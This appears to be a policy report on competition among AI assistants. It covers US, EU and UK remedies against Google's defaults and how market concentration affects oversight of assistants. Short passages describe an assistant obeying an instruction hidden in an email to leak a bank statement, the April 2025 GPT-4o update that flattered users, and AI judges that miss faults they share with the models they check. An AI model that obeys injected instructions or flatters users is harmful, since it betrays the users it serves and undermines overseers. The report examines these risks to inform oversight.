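| Inattention | A third of desktop users never consider switching, but few would leave Google if they did | May hold quick requests on phones; can't explain ChatGPT's rise | Strong / weak |
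| Not knowing the rivals | The main source of the default's power | Matters less for ChatGPT and Gemini, more for small assistants | Strong / moderate |
| Effort and lost data | About $2 of effort on a desktop | Little effort to start, but memory and connected apps may tie people down | Strong / weak |
| Closed device functions | Little effect on how well a rival engine works | Rivals do worse at phone tasks; the effect on market share is unknown | Moderate / moderate |
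| Using only one provider | Very common | Less common, but could grow when assistants act for people | Moderate / moderate |
| Learning from users | Small gains from more data | Clear gains in coding, mixed ones in chat; returns to scale unknown | Moderate / weak |
| Cost of competing | High, and a large user base spreads it | Very high for the best models, but followers catch up within months | Moderate / moderate |
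| Similar needs | Google leads in most subjects | Leaders differ by task, especially at work | Strong / moderate |
| Profits that pay for defaults | Search ads fund payments to Apple and others | Google can use search profits for Gemini; the effect on its share is unclear | Strong / weak |

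## What are courts and regulators doing about default assistants, and will it work?

A US court has limited the contracts that make Google's products the default, the European Commission has ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants, and Britain's competition authority wants to list assistants on a choice screen. The American limits are in force but under appeal. Most of the European changes are due in 2027, and the British authority had not decided by early November 2026.

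### The American ruling

After Mehta found that Google had broken the law, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell Chrome, stop paying for defaults and show choice screens. In September 2025 he refused all three requests and restricted Google's contracts instead.

The restrictions cover Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google can no longer require a phone maker to install any of them as a condition of licensing the Play Store, Android's main app store. It also cannot make payment for one product depend on the placement of another, so a phone maker could take Google's money for the search box and give the assistant slot to Anthropic. Partners may also install a rival's search engine, browser or AI product alongside Google's.

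The final judgment of 5 December 2025 also requires Google to renegotiate every year any contract that makes its search engine or AI app the default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). Most of the judgment took effect in February 2026 and will last six years.

Google can still win the same position each year, but rivals get a regular chance to make a better offer. This market can change a lot in a year. Claude's share of visits to assistants' websites grew about fivefold in the year to October 2026, so a phone maker might well choose differently now than it would have a year earlier.

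Although nobody had accused Google of monopolising assistants, Mehta included Gemini because he saw chatbots as a threat to search engines and didn't want Google to use its dominance in search to win the new market too. But he let Google keep favouring Gemini inside its own products, such as Chrome, since Meta and Microsoft promote their assistants the same way. He also didn't order Google to give rival assistants access to the phone functions Gemini uses.

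### Sharing data and search results

The judgment also requires Google to help companies that want to compete with it in search. They get a one-time list of the web pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely it is to be spam, but they must collect the pages' contents on their own. Google must also share, at least twice, records of what people searched for and clicked on.

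These companies can also buy search results from Google for five years. They can use them for up to 40% of their queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to encourage them to build their own search technology.

AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can qualify for all this, and some may need it more than Bing does. Assistants look things up on the web, and witnesses told Mehta that a new company could build an index good enough for 80% of queries fairly soon. The other 20% are much harder because they depend on obscure pages, such as the manual for a discontinued boiler.

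The judge did not make Google share the data it uses to train Gemini. There was little evidence that Google's search data had made Gemini any better than its competitors.

### Why Google can go on paying

Mehta accepted that the payments discourage phone and browser makers from changing the default. He refused to ban the payments mainly because a ban might harm the companies that receive them.

Apple, for example, could keep Google as its default and get no payment, or take money from a worse search engine. If it kept Google, Google would save billions of dollars a year that it could spend strengthening its lead. If it switched, many users would go back to Google, and the new engine would probably pay less because it wouldn't have to outbid Google.

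Suppose a default position is worth $100 million a year to Google, $60 million to Bing and $20 million to the next bidder. Google wins it by paying slightly more than $60 million. If Google can't bid, Bing wins by paying slightly more than $20 million, and the phone maker loses about two-thirds of its income from the deal. Mehta feared that such losses would make phones more expensive and reduce innovation, and that small browser makers might suffer most.

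Generative AI made Mehta more comfortable with letting Google's payments continue. At the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called search the "biggest no fly zone" for Silicon Valley investors. By 2025, investors and technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might replace some searches. Mehta hoped this investment would keep Google from simply outbidding everyone if a better product appeared. He said he might reconsider banning the payments if competition did not recover.

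Generative AI thus made the ruling broader, because it covers Gemini, and also milder, because Google may still pay.

The hope that AI companies can compete for defaults seems optimistic. Investors' money lets them build good models, but how much a company can sensibly pay for a default depends on how much it earns from the extra users. Google already earns a lot from search ads, while most assistant users pay nothing and the leading AI companies still lose money. OpenAI might bid anyway to get people used to ChatGPT, but Google has the same reason to bid for Gemini.

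A phone maker may still want more than one assistant, as Samsung did when it added Perplexity to the Galaxy S26. The ban on exclusive deals protects that kind of arrangement, so it may help rivals more than the one-year limit does.

### What each side wants from the appeals court

Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole judgment. Its main argument, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, is that Mehta used the wrong test. He asked whether the contracts seemed capable of helping Google keep its monopoly. Google says a court should ask this only after finding that the contracts shut rivals out unfairly. Otherwise, it argues, a company could break the law just by offering the best product at the best price.

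The Justice Department replies in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) that even the company with the best product is not allowed to block rivals from the most efficient way of reaching customers.

A lot in Google's appeal depends on its contracts with Apple and Mozilla. By Google's count, 28% of US searches go through Safari and Firefox and 19% through Android devices, while slightly more than half go through channels where nobody alleges wrongdoing. Google argues that if the appeals court finds the browser contracts lawful, the Android contracts cover too few searches to support the ruling against it. The Justice Department argues that the ruling should stand even then.

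Google also says that Mehta had no legal basis for giving AI companies access to its data and search results. It points out that their products did not exist when it signed the disputed contracts, and that OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024. ChatGPT's share has since fallen a long way, but Google's legal argument doesn't depend on the number. A remedy is supposed to repair the harm a company did, and the court never found that Google had harmed competition among assistants.

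The Justice Department answers that AI companies may be the strongest challengers to Google's search engine, and that without these remedies Google could shut them out as it did its older rivals. This is a reasonable argument for limiting Google's future contracts, but a weaker one for giving an AI company Google's data, unless that company plans to compete in search.

Google is less opposed to the limits on Gemini contracts. According to Mehta, Google's own proposed remedies would have barred it from requiring phone makers to take Gemini in order to get the Play Store. The appeals court could therefore deny AI companies the data and still leave limits on Gemini contracts in place.

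The government has appealed too, because it still wants a ban on payments. It argues that under a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, a court must first work out which remedies would restore competition, and may consider the harm to other businesses only when choosing among those. The Justice Department says Mehta never decided whether competition could recover while the payments continued. It wants the court to act soon, before Google can use its search profits against AI rivals.

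If the government wins this point, Mehta will probably have to consider the ban again. The remedies stay in force in the meantime.

### The European orders

The European Commission has focused on what rival assistants can do on an Android phone. On 16 July 2026 it issued two orders under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the orders are binding but carry no fines, because they only specify how Google must meet its existing duties. The Commission would need a separate investigation to penalise Google for breaking them.

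The first order requires Google to let rival services use the same device functions as its own services (interoperability). It covers the 11 Android features that give Gemini its advantage on phones. Google must provide them for free on every maker's Android phones, and they must work as well for rivals as for Gemini.

A rival assistant doesn't have to be the default to use these features. Someone could leave the home button set to Gemini and still ask Claude aloud to reply to a message. When Google adds a new ability to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals the same ability at the same time, so that they aren't always a version behind.

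The second order requires Google to share anonymised search data at a price set by a formula. Chatbots that can search the web are eligible to receive it, as they are in the US.

| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Start sharing search data |
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft rules for certifying assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final rules and start accepting applications |
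| 1 August 2027 | Open the Android features, apart from simultaneous wake words |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once |

These are the latest possible dates, and the features could arrive earlier if Google releases Android 18 before August. Even so, rivals may have to wait a year after the decision, which is long enough for an assistant to gain or lose many users.

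The European Commission says that under the order, phone makers may still choose the preset apps and make money from them. So in Europe, Google must open Android's functions but can still pay for Gemini to be the default, within the limits of other laws. The US court limits such deals but doesn't require Google to open the functions.

### Should Google certify its rivals?

An assistant that can read someone's messages and operate their apps can also do a lot of damage. It might follow an instruction that a criminal has hidden in an email and send the criminal the person's bank statement. Google can therefore require assistants to meet privacy and security standards before they can use five of the 11 features. These five features let assistants collect data from apps, respond to the user's situation, operate apps in two different ways, and change phone settings.

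Google and independent certifiers will assess the applicants, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. A company that applies on the first day, 1 May 2027, should have an answer about two months before the August deadline.

Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis objects that these five are the features a rival needs most. Google writes the detailed rules, approves the independent certifiers and chooses who hears appeals. Some conditions are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of letting AI act for people. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users.

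According to the same analysis, the Commission was stricter with Apple. In an earlier decision about opening iPhone functions, it said that a company in Apple's position could not decide which outsiders benefit.

There is a good case for some kind of check, since a badly protected assistant would harm people who had no way of judging it. But Google has an obvious interest in finding faults in ChatGPT and Claude, so it would be better for someone else to write the tests and apply them to Gemini as well. The four-week limit prevents endless delay, but it doesn't help a company that fails and has to apply again.

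Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether Google is complying. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission's draft would have made Google publish regular progress reports. The final version requires Google to publish a report only when it finishes each feature, and other reports become public only if the Commission asks. Small AI companies would struggle to complain about problems that appear only in confidential reports.

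Google is challenging both orders in the EU's General Court. Its senior director of competition, Oliver Bethell, argues that people ask Google about illnesses and failing relationships, and that sharing those searches without proper safeguards could cause "irreversible harm" (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

The strongest argument against the second order is that removing names may not be enough to anonymise searches. Someone who looks up a rare disease, a small village and a particular school reveals a lot about who they are. The European Commission says its method has several layers of protection, and it lets Google check whether a company poses a serious security or privacy risk before sharing data with it. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this will work until Google starts sharing the data.

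The argument is weaker against the Android order, which lets each person decide whether an assistant may see their data. The challenge does not automatically suspend either order. Google would have to ask the court separately for a suspension.

### Assistants on British choice screens

On 23 September 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) proposed that Google show people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome. Assistants could be on the list if they met technical and security requirements. People would be asked every year whether they wanted to change their default.

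Under the plan, people could not skip the first screen but could skip the yearly prompt, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). They could also try a rival for at least a week before committing. *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age*, an academic response to the January version of the plan, welcomed this "test-drive" but objected to letting Google decide how many providers to show. The September version limits the screen to 12 providers, with a way to see the others.

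The plan concerns search, so if someone picked ChatGPT, it would answer what they typed into the search bar, but Gemini could still answer when they held the power button. The choice screen could therefore change where people look things up without changing which assistant carries out tasks on their phone.

The CMA included assistants in the plan partly because Google's search engine has become more like an assistant. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google redesigned its search box in May 2026 and made it easier to continue from a search into a conversation. OpenAI (2026) had already told the CMA that ChatGPT works much like AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the CMA treats as part of search.

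Google replies that assistants fall outside the search services the CMA can regulate in this case. That argument has some support, since the CMA left the Gemini assistant out when it defined those services. But if AI Mode counts as a search service, it is hard to see why the CMA should exclude an assistant that answers the same questions from the same kinds of sources.

A more practical objection is that assistants might handle some searches badly. Many people type a website's name into the search bar to get there. Someone who chose an assistant and got three paragraphs about their bank instead of a link to its website would probably switch back to Google quickly.

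### Who would get a place?

If more than 12 services qualified, the five most popular would get a place, and the other seven places would be filled at random for each screen. DuckDuckGo complains that if 25 qualified, services outside the top five would each appear on only 35% of screens (Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*). This is because 20 services would compete for seven places.

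If ten of the 25 were assistants and the CMA left them out, only ten services would compete for those seven places, and each would appear on 70% of screens. Google also warns that assistants could push smaller search engines off the list. The arithmetic supports this warning, although Google has its own reasons for giving it.

For the first six months, the CMA would measure popularity by Play Store downloads. DuckDuckGo says this favours assistants, which people also download to write letters or make pictures. It describes itself as the UK's third most popular search engine, but it could lose its place in the top five to apps that people rarely use for search.

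According to EconoTimes, DuckDuckGo also says the share of people choosing it in France tripled after it reached the top five there. The growing popularity that got it into the top five may explain some of that increase, but the size of the increase suggests that position matters too.

DuckDuckGo also complains that the plan leaves out 30 million Android phones that people already own. The Russian choice screen did reach existing phones, but its success probably owed more to Yandex's popularity. Including existing phones would probably help DuckDuckGo, but much less than the Russian figures suggest.

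OpenAI supports letting assistants in but doesn't want Google to decide which ones qualify. Under the plan, Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. OpenAI wants clearer criteria and quick checks by the regulator, much as critics of the EU's certification scheme do.

The CMA was still studying responses on the Google search user choice rule on 5 November (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*). It expects to decide by the end of 2026.

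### Which remedies would change what people use?

Some remedies could make a rival the default or get people to try it, while others improve the rival or prompt people to choose.

| Remedy | What it changes | Likely effect on the use of assistants |
|---|---|---|
| One-year deals (US) | Rivals can bid for the default every year | Large on phones where the default changes, otherwise none |
| Ban on payments (US, refused so far) | Google can't bid | Depends on whether phone makers would still choose Google |
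| Choice screen (UK) | People must think about the choice, and switching is easy | Small, except for assistants that people already know |
| Test drive (UK) | People can correct a wrong belief about a rival's quality | Could be large, if people use it |
| Shared search data (US and EU) | Rivals' search results get a little better | Probably small |
| Open Android features (EU) | Rivals can do more on the phone | Could be large for phone tasks |

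#### Getting people to try a rival

In the Bing experiment, people switched in large numbers only after using Bing, so the test drive is the most promising part of the British plan. But the researchers paid people to try Bing, and even $1 persuaded many of them. The CMA would rely on curiosity, and nobody knows how many people would try a rival without being paid.

The fairest way to end the week-long trial would be to make people choose again. If the rival stayed unless they changed back, some people would keep it out of forgetfulness, as happened in the group that had Bing as its default for two days. Returning everyone to Google automatically would have a similar problem, because some people who liked the rival would forget to switch back to it.

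The American limits could get many more people to try a rival, because a new default reaches everyone who buys the phone. But a phone maker would have to choose the rival, and Google is still allowed to outbid it. A payment ban would make phone makers more likely to choose a rival, though it is hard to say how much more likely. In Allcott and colleagues' simulation, Bing took over the defaults and Google lost much of its market share. Mehta, however, expected that most companies would at first keep Google without being paid, which would barely change its share.

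It is also unclear how much a ban would help assistants. The government describes it as a ban on search-related payments, so Google might still be able to pay for Gemini's position, depending on the court's wording.

#### Asking people to choose

When people in the Bing experiment simply had to choose a search engine, hardly any left Google. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) told the CMA that choice screens alone had failed to change the market in Europe. Mehta gave the same reason, among others, for refusing to order them in the US.

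A British choice screen would probably help ChatGPT most, because nearly everyone has heard of it. That would make search less concentrated, but the screen would do little for Claude or Perplexity, and even less for a start-up that appears on only a third of screens.

#### Making the rival better

Sharing search data had almost no effect in Allcott and colleagues' simulation, partly because Google users would never notice that Bing had improved. ChatGPT's more than one billion users would notice better answers to obscure questions, but since they already use ChatGPT, better answers are more likely to keep them than to attract new users.

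Opening Android's features could matter more, at least to people who use an assistant for tasks on their phone, but we can't estimate how much from the search experiments.

People also have to find out that the rival has improved. Someone who tried ChatGPT on their phone in 2026 and found that it couldn't send a text may not try again in 2027. The European order would therefore work better with something like the British test drive, covering the assistant that the power button opens as well as search. None of the three authorities has proposed that combination.

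If Google opens the features only in the EU, researchers could measure the effect by comparing how much people use rival assistants on Android phones there and elsewhere. They would need to start collecting data before August 2027.

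## Does concentration make deployed assistants easier or harder to oversee?

Concentration makes assistants easier to inspect but harder to restrict. If most people use one assistant, regulators and researchers know which one to examine, and a correction reaches nearly everyone at once. But so does a fault, and a regulator can hardly switch off an assistant that most people rely on.

Nobody seems to have compared how assistants are overseen in concentrated and fragmented markets, so the arguments on both sides rest on simple arithmetic, tests of how similar models are to one another, and a few incidents.

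### Fewer systems to inspect

A thorough inspection of an assistant costs about the same whether it has a million users or a billion. A regulator that can afford two inspections a year could cover all users if two companies shared the market, but only a fifth of them if ten companies shared it equally.

Safety work inside a company also costs less per user when the company has more users. If testing costs $50 million a year, that is 5 cents for each of a billion users, or $5 for each of 10 million. A large company can afford more testing but may not do it. A company with no serious rival has less to lose by skimping on testing, while companies in a close race may skimp to release first. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

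Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar argument about hiring. If all employers rank applicants with the same algorithm, an investigator who finds discrimination can trace it to that algorithm. If each employer uses its own, the outcome depends on all the rankings together and on which employer hires first. They say only that a single algorithm "might" make discrimination easier to detect and remove. An assistant is also harder to examine than a ranking, because its answers depend on how people phrase their questions and companies often change the model.

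Rare faults are also easier to find when an assistant has many users. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, it will occur 100 times a day in an assistant with a billion daily conversations, and once a day in one with ten million.

In April 2025, ChatGPT users found a fault that OpenAI had missed. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April had made the model flatter people and praise their bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

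OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and people who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

The flattery was easy to spot. But if a model slightly slanted its answers on one political question, users might never notice, because they don't see each other's conversations. Finding that kind of fault takes someone who can compare thousands of answers.

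### Laws that apply above a certain size

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT exceeds that threshold, and the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

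By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, public security, children and users' mental well-being. It must also submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks, and that other researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using the DSA to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

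The Commission hasn't settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for designation in 2023, think there is a case for making OpenAI assess the chat function too, as a system related to search. The scope matters because a fault like the flattery of April 2025 can appear in any conversation, including those without a web search.

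If those 159 million people were spread evenly over ten assistants, each would have about 16 million users and none would reach the threshold. Concentration therefore brings more people under the law's protection, but lawmakers could lower the threshold if the market became more fragmented.

The EU's AI Act relies less on size. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that assistants run on, are stricter for those with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, however few people use it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Commission can also add a model to this group, and must consider how many people and businesses use it when deciding.

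*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, quotes the Act's criteria for users, which appear in an annex. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. Neither criterion leads automatically to designation.

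Röttger and colleagues argue that wide use creates risks of its own, even if the model is not especially capable. One example is a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. This would hardly matter with a thousand users, but with a hundred million it could shift public opinion. They think such risks are less severe than those from models that could help people build weapons, but that some of the harm is almost certainly happening already.

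Counting a model's users is harder than counting an assistant's. Surveys don't help much, because people often don't know which model they are using. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies serving many users report how many people use each model they offer every month. The authorities would then add up the numbers for each model, leaving out only companies small enough to be exempt from reporting. People who reach an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Copilot would count towards that model's total. The Digital Services Act counts each service separately, so it can miss a model that many smaller services share.

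### When an assistant fails, how many people does it affect?

Suppose, for illustration, that every provider has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If one provider serves everyone, the expected share of users affected is 5%. With ten equal providers it is also 5%, because each has a tenth of the users and the same chance of a fault.

The difference is in how many people a fault affects at once. With one provider, there is a 5% chance that it affects everyone. With ten independent providers, at least six must fail together to affect more than half of users. The chance of that is

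*P* = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 10,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* providers out of ten. It comes to about 3 in a million.

But ten providers also give an overseer more faults to deal with. The chance that at least one of them has a serious fault during the year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

| Market | Expected share affected | Chance of any fault | Chance that over half are affected at once |
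|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent providers | 5% | 40% | 3 in a million |
| Ten providers, with a fifth of each one's risk common to all | 5% | 34% | 1% |
| Ten brands, six of them using the same model | 5% | 23% | 5% |

The third row assumes a 1% chance of a fault that hits all ten providers together, with the rest of each provider's risk independent. Even this small overlap makes a failure affecting most users several thousand times more likely. The last row assumes that all faults come from the model, so six brands that share a model fail together, with the same probability as a single provider.

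Some faults do more harm when they affect many people at once. If an assistant gives the wrong date for an election, the error is much worse if everyone hears it at once, because nobody's friends can correct them. A wrong dose for a medicine harms each person separately, so ten small failures are about as bad as one large one. A large failure also leaves people without another assistant to turn to.

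The real market lies between one provider and ten. ChatGPT had about 46% of monthly users in May 2026, so more than half of users would be affected if it failed together with Gemini or Claude. If faults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.5%, or slightly more counting the smaller assistants. But ChatGPT has about 81% of sessions, so a fault in ChatGPT alone would affect more than half of sessions, and the chance is back to 5%.

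### Do different assistants make the same mistakes?

Ten providers are as safe as the table suggests only if they fail independently. Some don't, because they use the same models. Copilot and Perplexity both use models from other companies, and Apple builds the models behind its new Siri on Google's Gemini.

Outsiders may not know when two products share a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The match is almost certainly not a coincidence, but the cause could be a mistake in the data rather than a shared model.

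Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Across all pairs in that dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

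More recent studies also find that capable models tend to fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. But someone who trusted the majority answer would have been right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for someone who used only the best model.

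*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets in which AI models traded. Two highly capable models from different companies were more alike in their errors than two weaker models from the same company. If this also holds for assistants, better models could make the assistant market less diverse even as more companies enter it.

#### How much protection is left?

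Using several models still helps, though much less than it would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI systems write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

They then combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. That is a useful improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

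Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found something similar for twelve models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share of the possible gain was less than 30%.

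It may be possible to choose models that fail more independently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how alike 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since texts that share patterns compress much better together than apart. They then gave the models other tests and scored each pair on how often both made the same mistakes, with zero meaning no more often than chance. The score was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. A regulator could use this method to check whether ten brands are really ten different systems, without access to the models themselves.

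#### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Some of this correlation may come from the questions. If a question is very hard, most models will get it wrong even if they have nothing in common. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of the questions, most of the extra agreement disappeared, including in data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.)

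But Jo and colleagues also show that this correction can go too far. It measures a question's difficulty only by how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, it treats the questions in that blind spot as hard and finds no correlation left to explain. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right for the well-known commercial models.

The same problem affects a result about forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But forecasters who all answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, so a high correlation doesn't by itself show that the models reason alike. All three also overestimated how often the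 answer would be "yes", which is better evidence that they do.

When every assistant gives the same wrong answer, the reason matters for policy, though not for the people who get that answer. If the assistants are wrong because the question is hard, adding more companies won't help.

Correlated errors also make it riskier to use one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An overseer who relies on such a judge will miss the faults the models share.

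These tests measure wrong answers and errors in code. Many serious faults come from a company's decisions, such as releasing a bad update or storing data carelessly, and there is less reason to expect companies to make those mistakes at the same time. For example, Claude and Gemini did not receive OpenAI's April 2025 update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately built models may share weaknesses, but having several providers probably helps more with faults like that update than with wrong answers.

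### Could a regulator suspend an assistant that most people rely on?

Governments have taken assistants and models off the market before. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, when far fewer people used it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

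The American order shows that a government can act quickly against a leading company, but it was an easy case. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models remained available, so Claude's users still had an assistant.

Suspending ChatGPT altogether would be much harder. Its users would turn to other assistants, which might not have enough computing power to serve them. If an assistant with a share *s* of all use disappears and everyone goes elsewhere, the load on the remaining assistants is multiplied by

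1 / (1 − *s*)

If ten assistants had equal shares of use, suspending one would raise the load on the others by 11%. ChatGPT has about 81% of sessions, so suspending it would leave its rivals to handle more than five times as many as they do now. Session counts probably exaggerate ChatGPT's share, but even if its share were 57%, as it is for web visits, the load on its rivals would more than double. Claude had a brief outage in March 2026 after a much smaller rush of new users.

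If a regulator suspended ChatGPT, people would lose access to their saved conversations, and companies that had built it into their work would have to stop that work or improvise. The regulator would need to believe that the fault was worse than the disruption. OpenAI would know that, so the threat of a suspension wouldn't deter it much. Large banks have a similar advantage when governments can't risk letting them fail.

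A regulator could more realistically order a company to go back to an earlier version of its model. OpenAI did this voluntarily in April 2025, and people could keep using ChatGPT throughout. Concentration helps because one order to one company would protect most users within a day or so. But the order only works if the earlier version is still available and doesn't have the same fault. If someone discovered a way to steal data from every version of ChatGPT, going back to an earlier one wouldn't help.

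Financial regulators are preparing for the failure of a supplier that many firms share. The UK's critical third parties regime lets the Treasury designate companies whose failure could threaten the financial system and so place them under supervision. Regulators created the regime because so many banks depended on the same few cloud companies, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI models now pose the same problem. Each bank may have good reasons for choosing the most popular model, but when many banks choose it, a single fault could affect them all. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), designations of major AI providers should come by the end of 2026.

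The British regime protects the financial system, so it wouldn't cover someone at home who asks an assistant for pension advice. But regulators could ask the makers of popular assistants to prepare in the same way, such as with a tested plan for going back to an earlier model and a way for people to take their data elsewhere.

### How much can an assistant change what people do?

An assistant's number of users doesn't show how much it influences them. Performative power is a measure of how far a platform's design choices change what its users do. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated it for search engines. In simplified notation, it is

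*PP* = max over *a* of the average of |*z*₀(*q*) − *z*ₐ(*q*)|

Here *q* is a search, *z*₀ is what the person does with the current design, and *z*ₐ is what they would do with an alternative design *a*. In the search experiment, *z* is 1 if the person clicks on the result that normally comes first, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the largest average change in behaviour across all possible designs. If people always clicked on the page they liked best, wherever it appeared, rearranging the results would not change their clicks and the platform's performative power would be zero.

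Researchers built a browser extension that secretly rearranged search results at random. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks. When it moved the result down two places, the result lost more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%. The effects on Bing were larger, but less certain because few participants used it.

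If 40 out of 100 people click on a page when it is the top result, only about 23 would click on the same page in second place. The estimates are a lower limit on Google's power, since the researchers tried only a few designs and Google could choose any. The study also had few participants, and a click is a small decision. Someone who clicks on a different but equally good page loses nothing.

Averaged over everyone in the market, an assistant's influence grows with its market share. Suppose a change to an assistant's answers would alter the decisions of 10% of its users. If the assistant has 80% of the market, the change affects 8% of people in the market, and if it has 10%, only 1%. With several assistants, their influences may also partly cancel out, unless the models share the same bias.

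We don't have a comparable estimate for assistants. Their influence could be greater than a search engine's because people often get a single answer instead of a page of links, and can't see what the assistant left out. It could also be smaller if people treat the answer as a suggestion and check it.

Researchers could test this by adapting the browser extension. When someone asks ChatGPT to recommend a laptop, the extension could change the order of the laptops and record which one the person looks up. Changing an answer's wording or reasoning without people noticing would be harder. OpenAI could run such tests easily, and probably has data from past ones. Approved researchers could request some of this data under the Digital Services Act if it bears on a risk the law covers.

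This kind of experiment is useful for oversight because it doesn't require anyone to decide which companies compete with each other. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues only had to measure what happened when the page changed, while Google and the US government have spent years arguing over whether Amazon and Expedia are Google's rivals.

### Do users leave unsafe assistants?

In many markets, companies take care because careless ones lose customers. This pressure works poorly for the safety of assistants, because people can't easily tell which assistants are safe. Zou found that most American users don't know whether their assistant's maker trains on their conversations, which is much easier to look up than how well the company tests its models.

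People still form strong opinions about which companies to trust. In the same survey, Zou found that 60% of people who knew of Gemini but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. Some of them may have read about Google's safety record, but many were probably judging a familiar name. If so, a well-known company can keep people's trust long after its testing gets worse, and a newcomer gains little from being careful.

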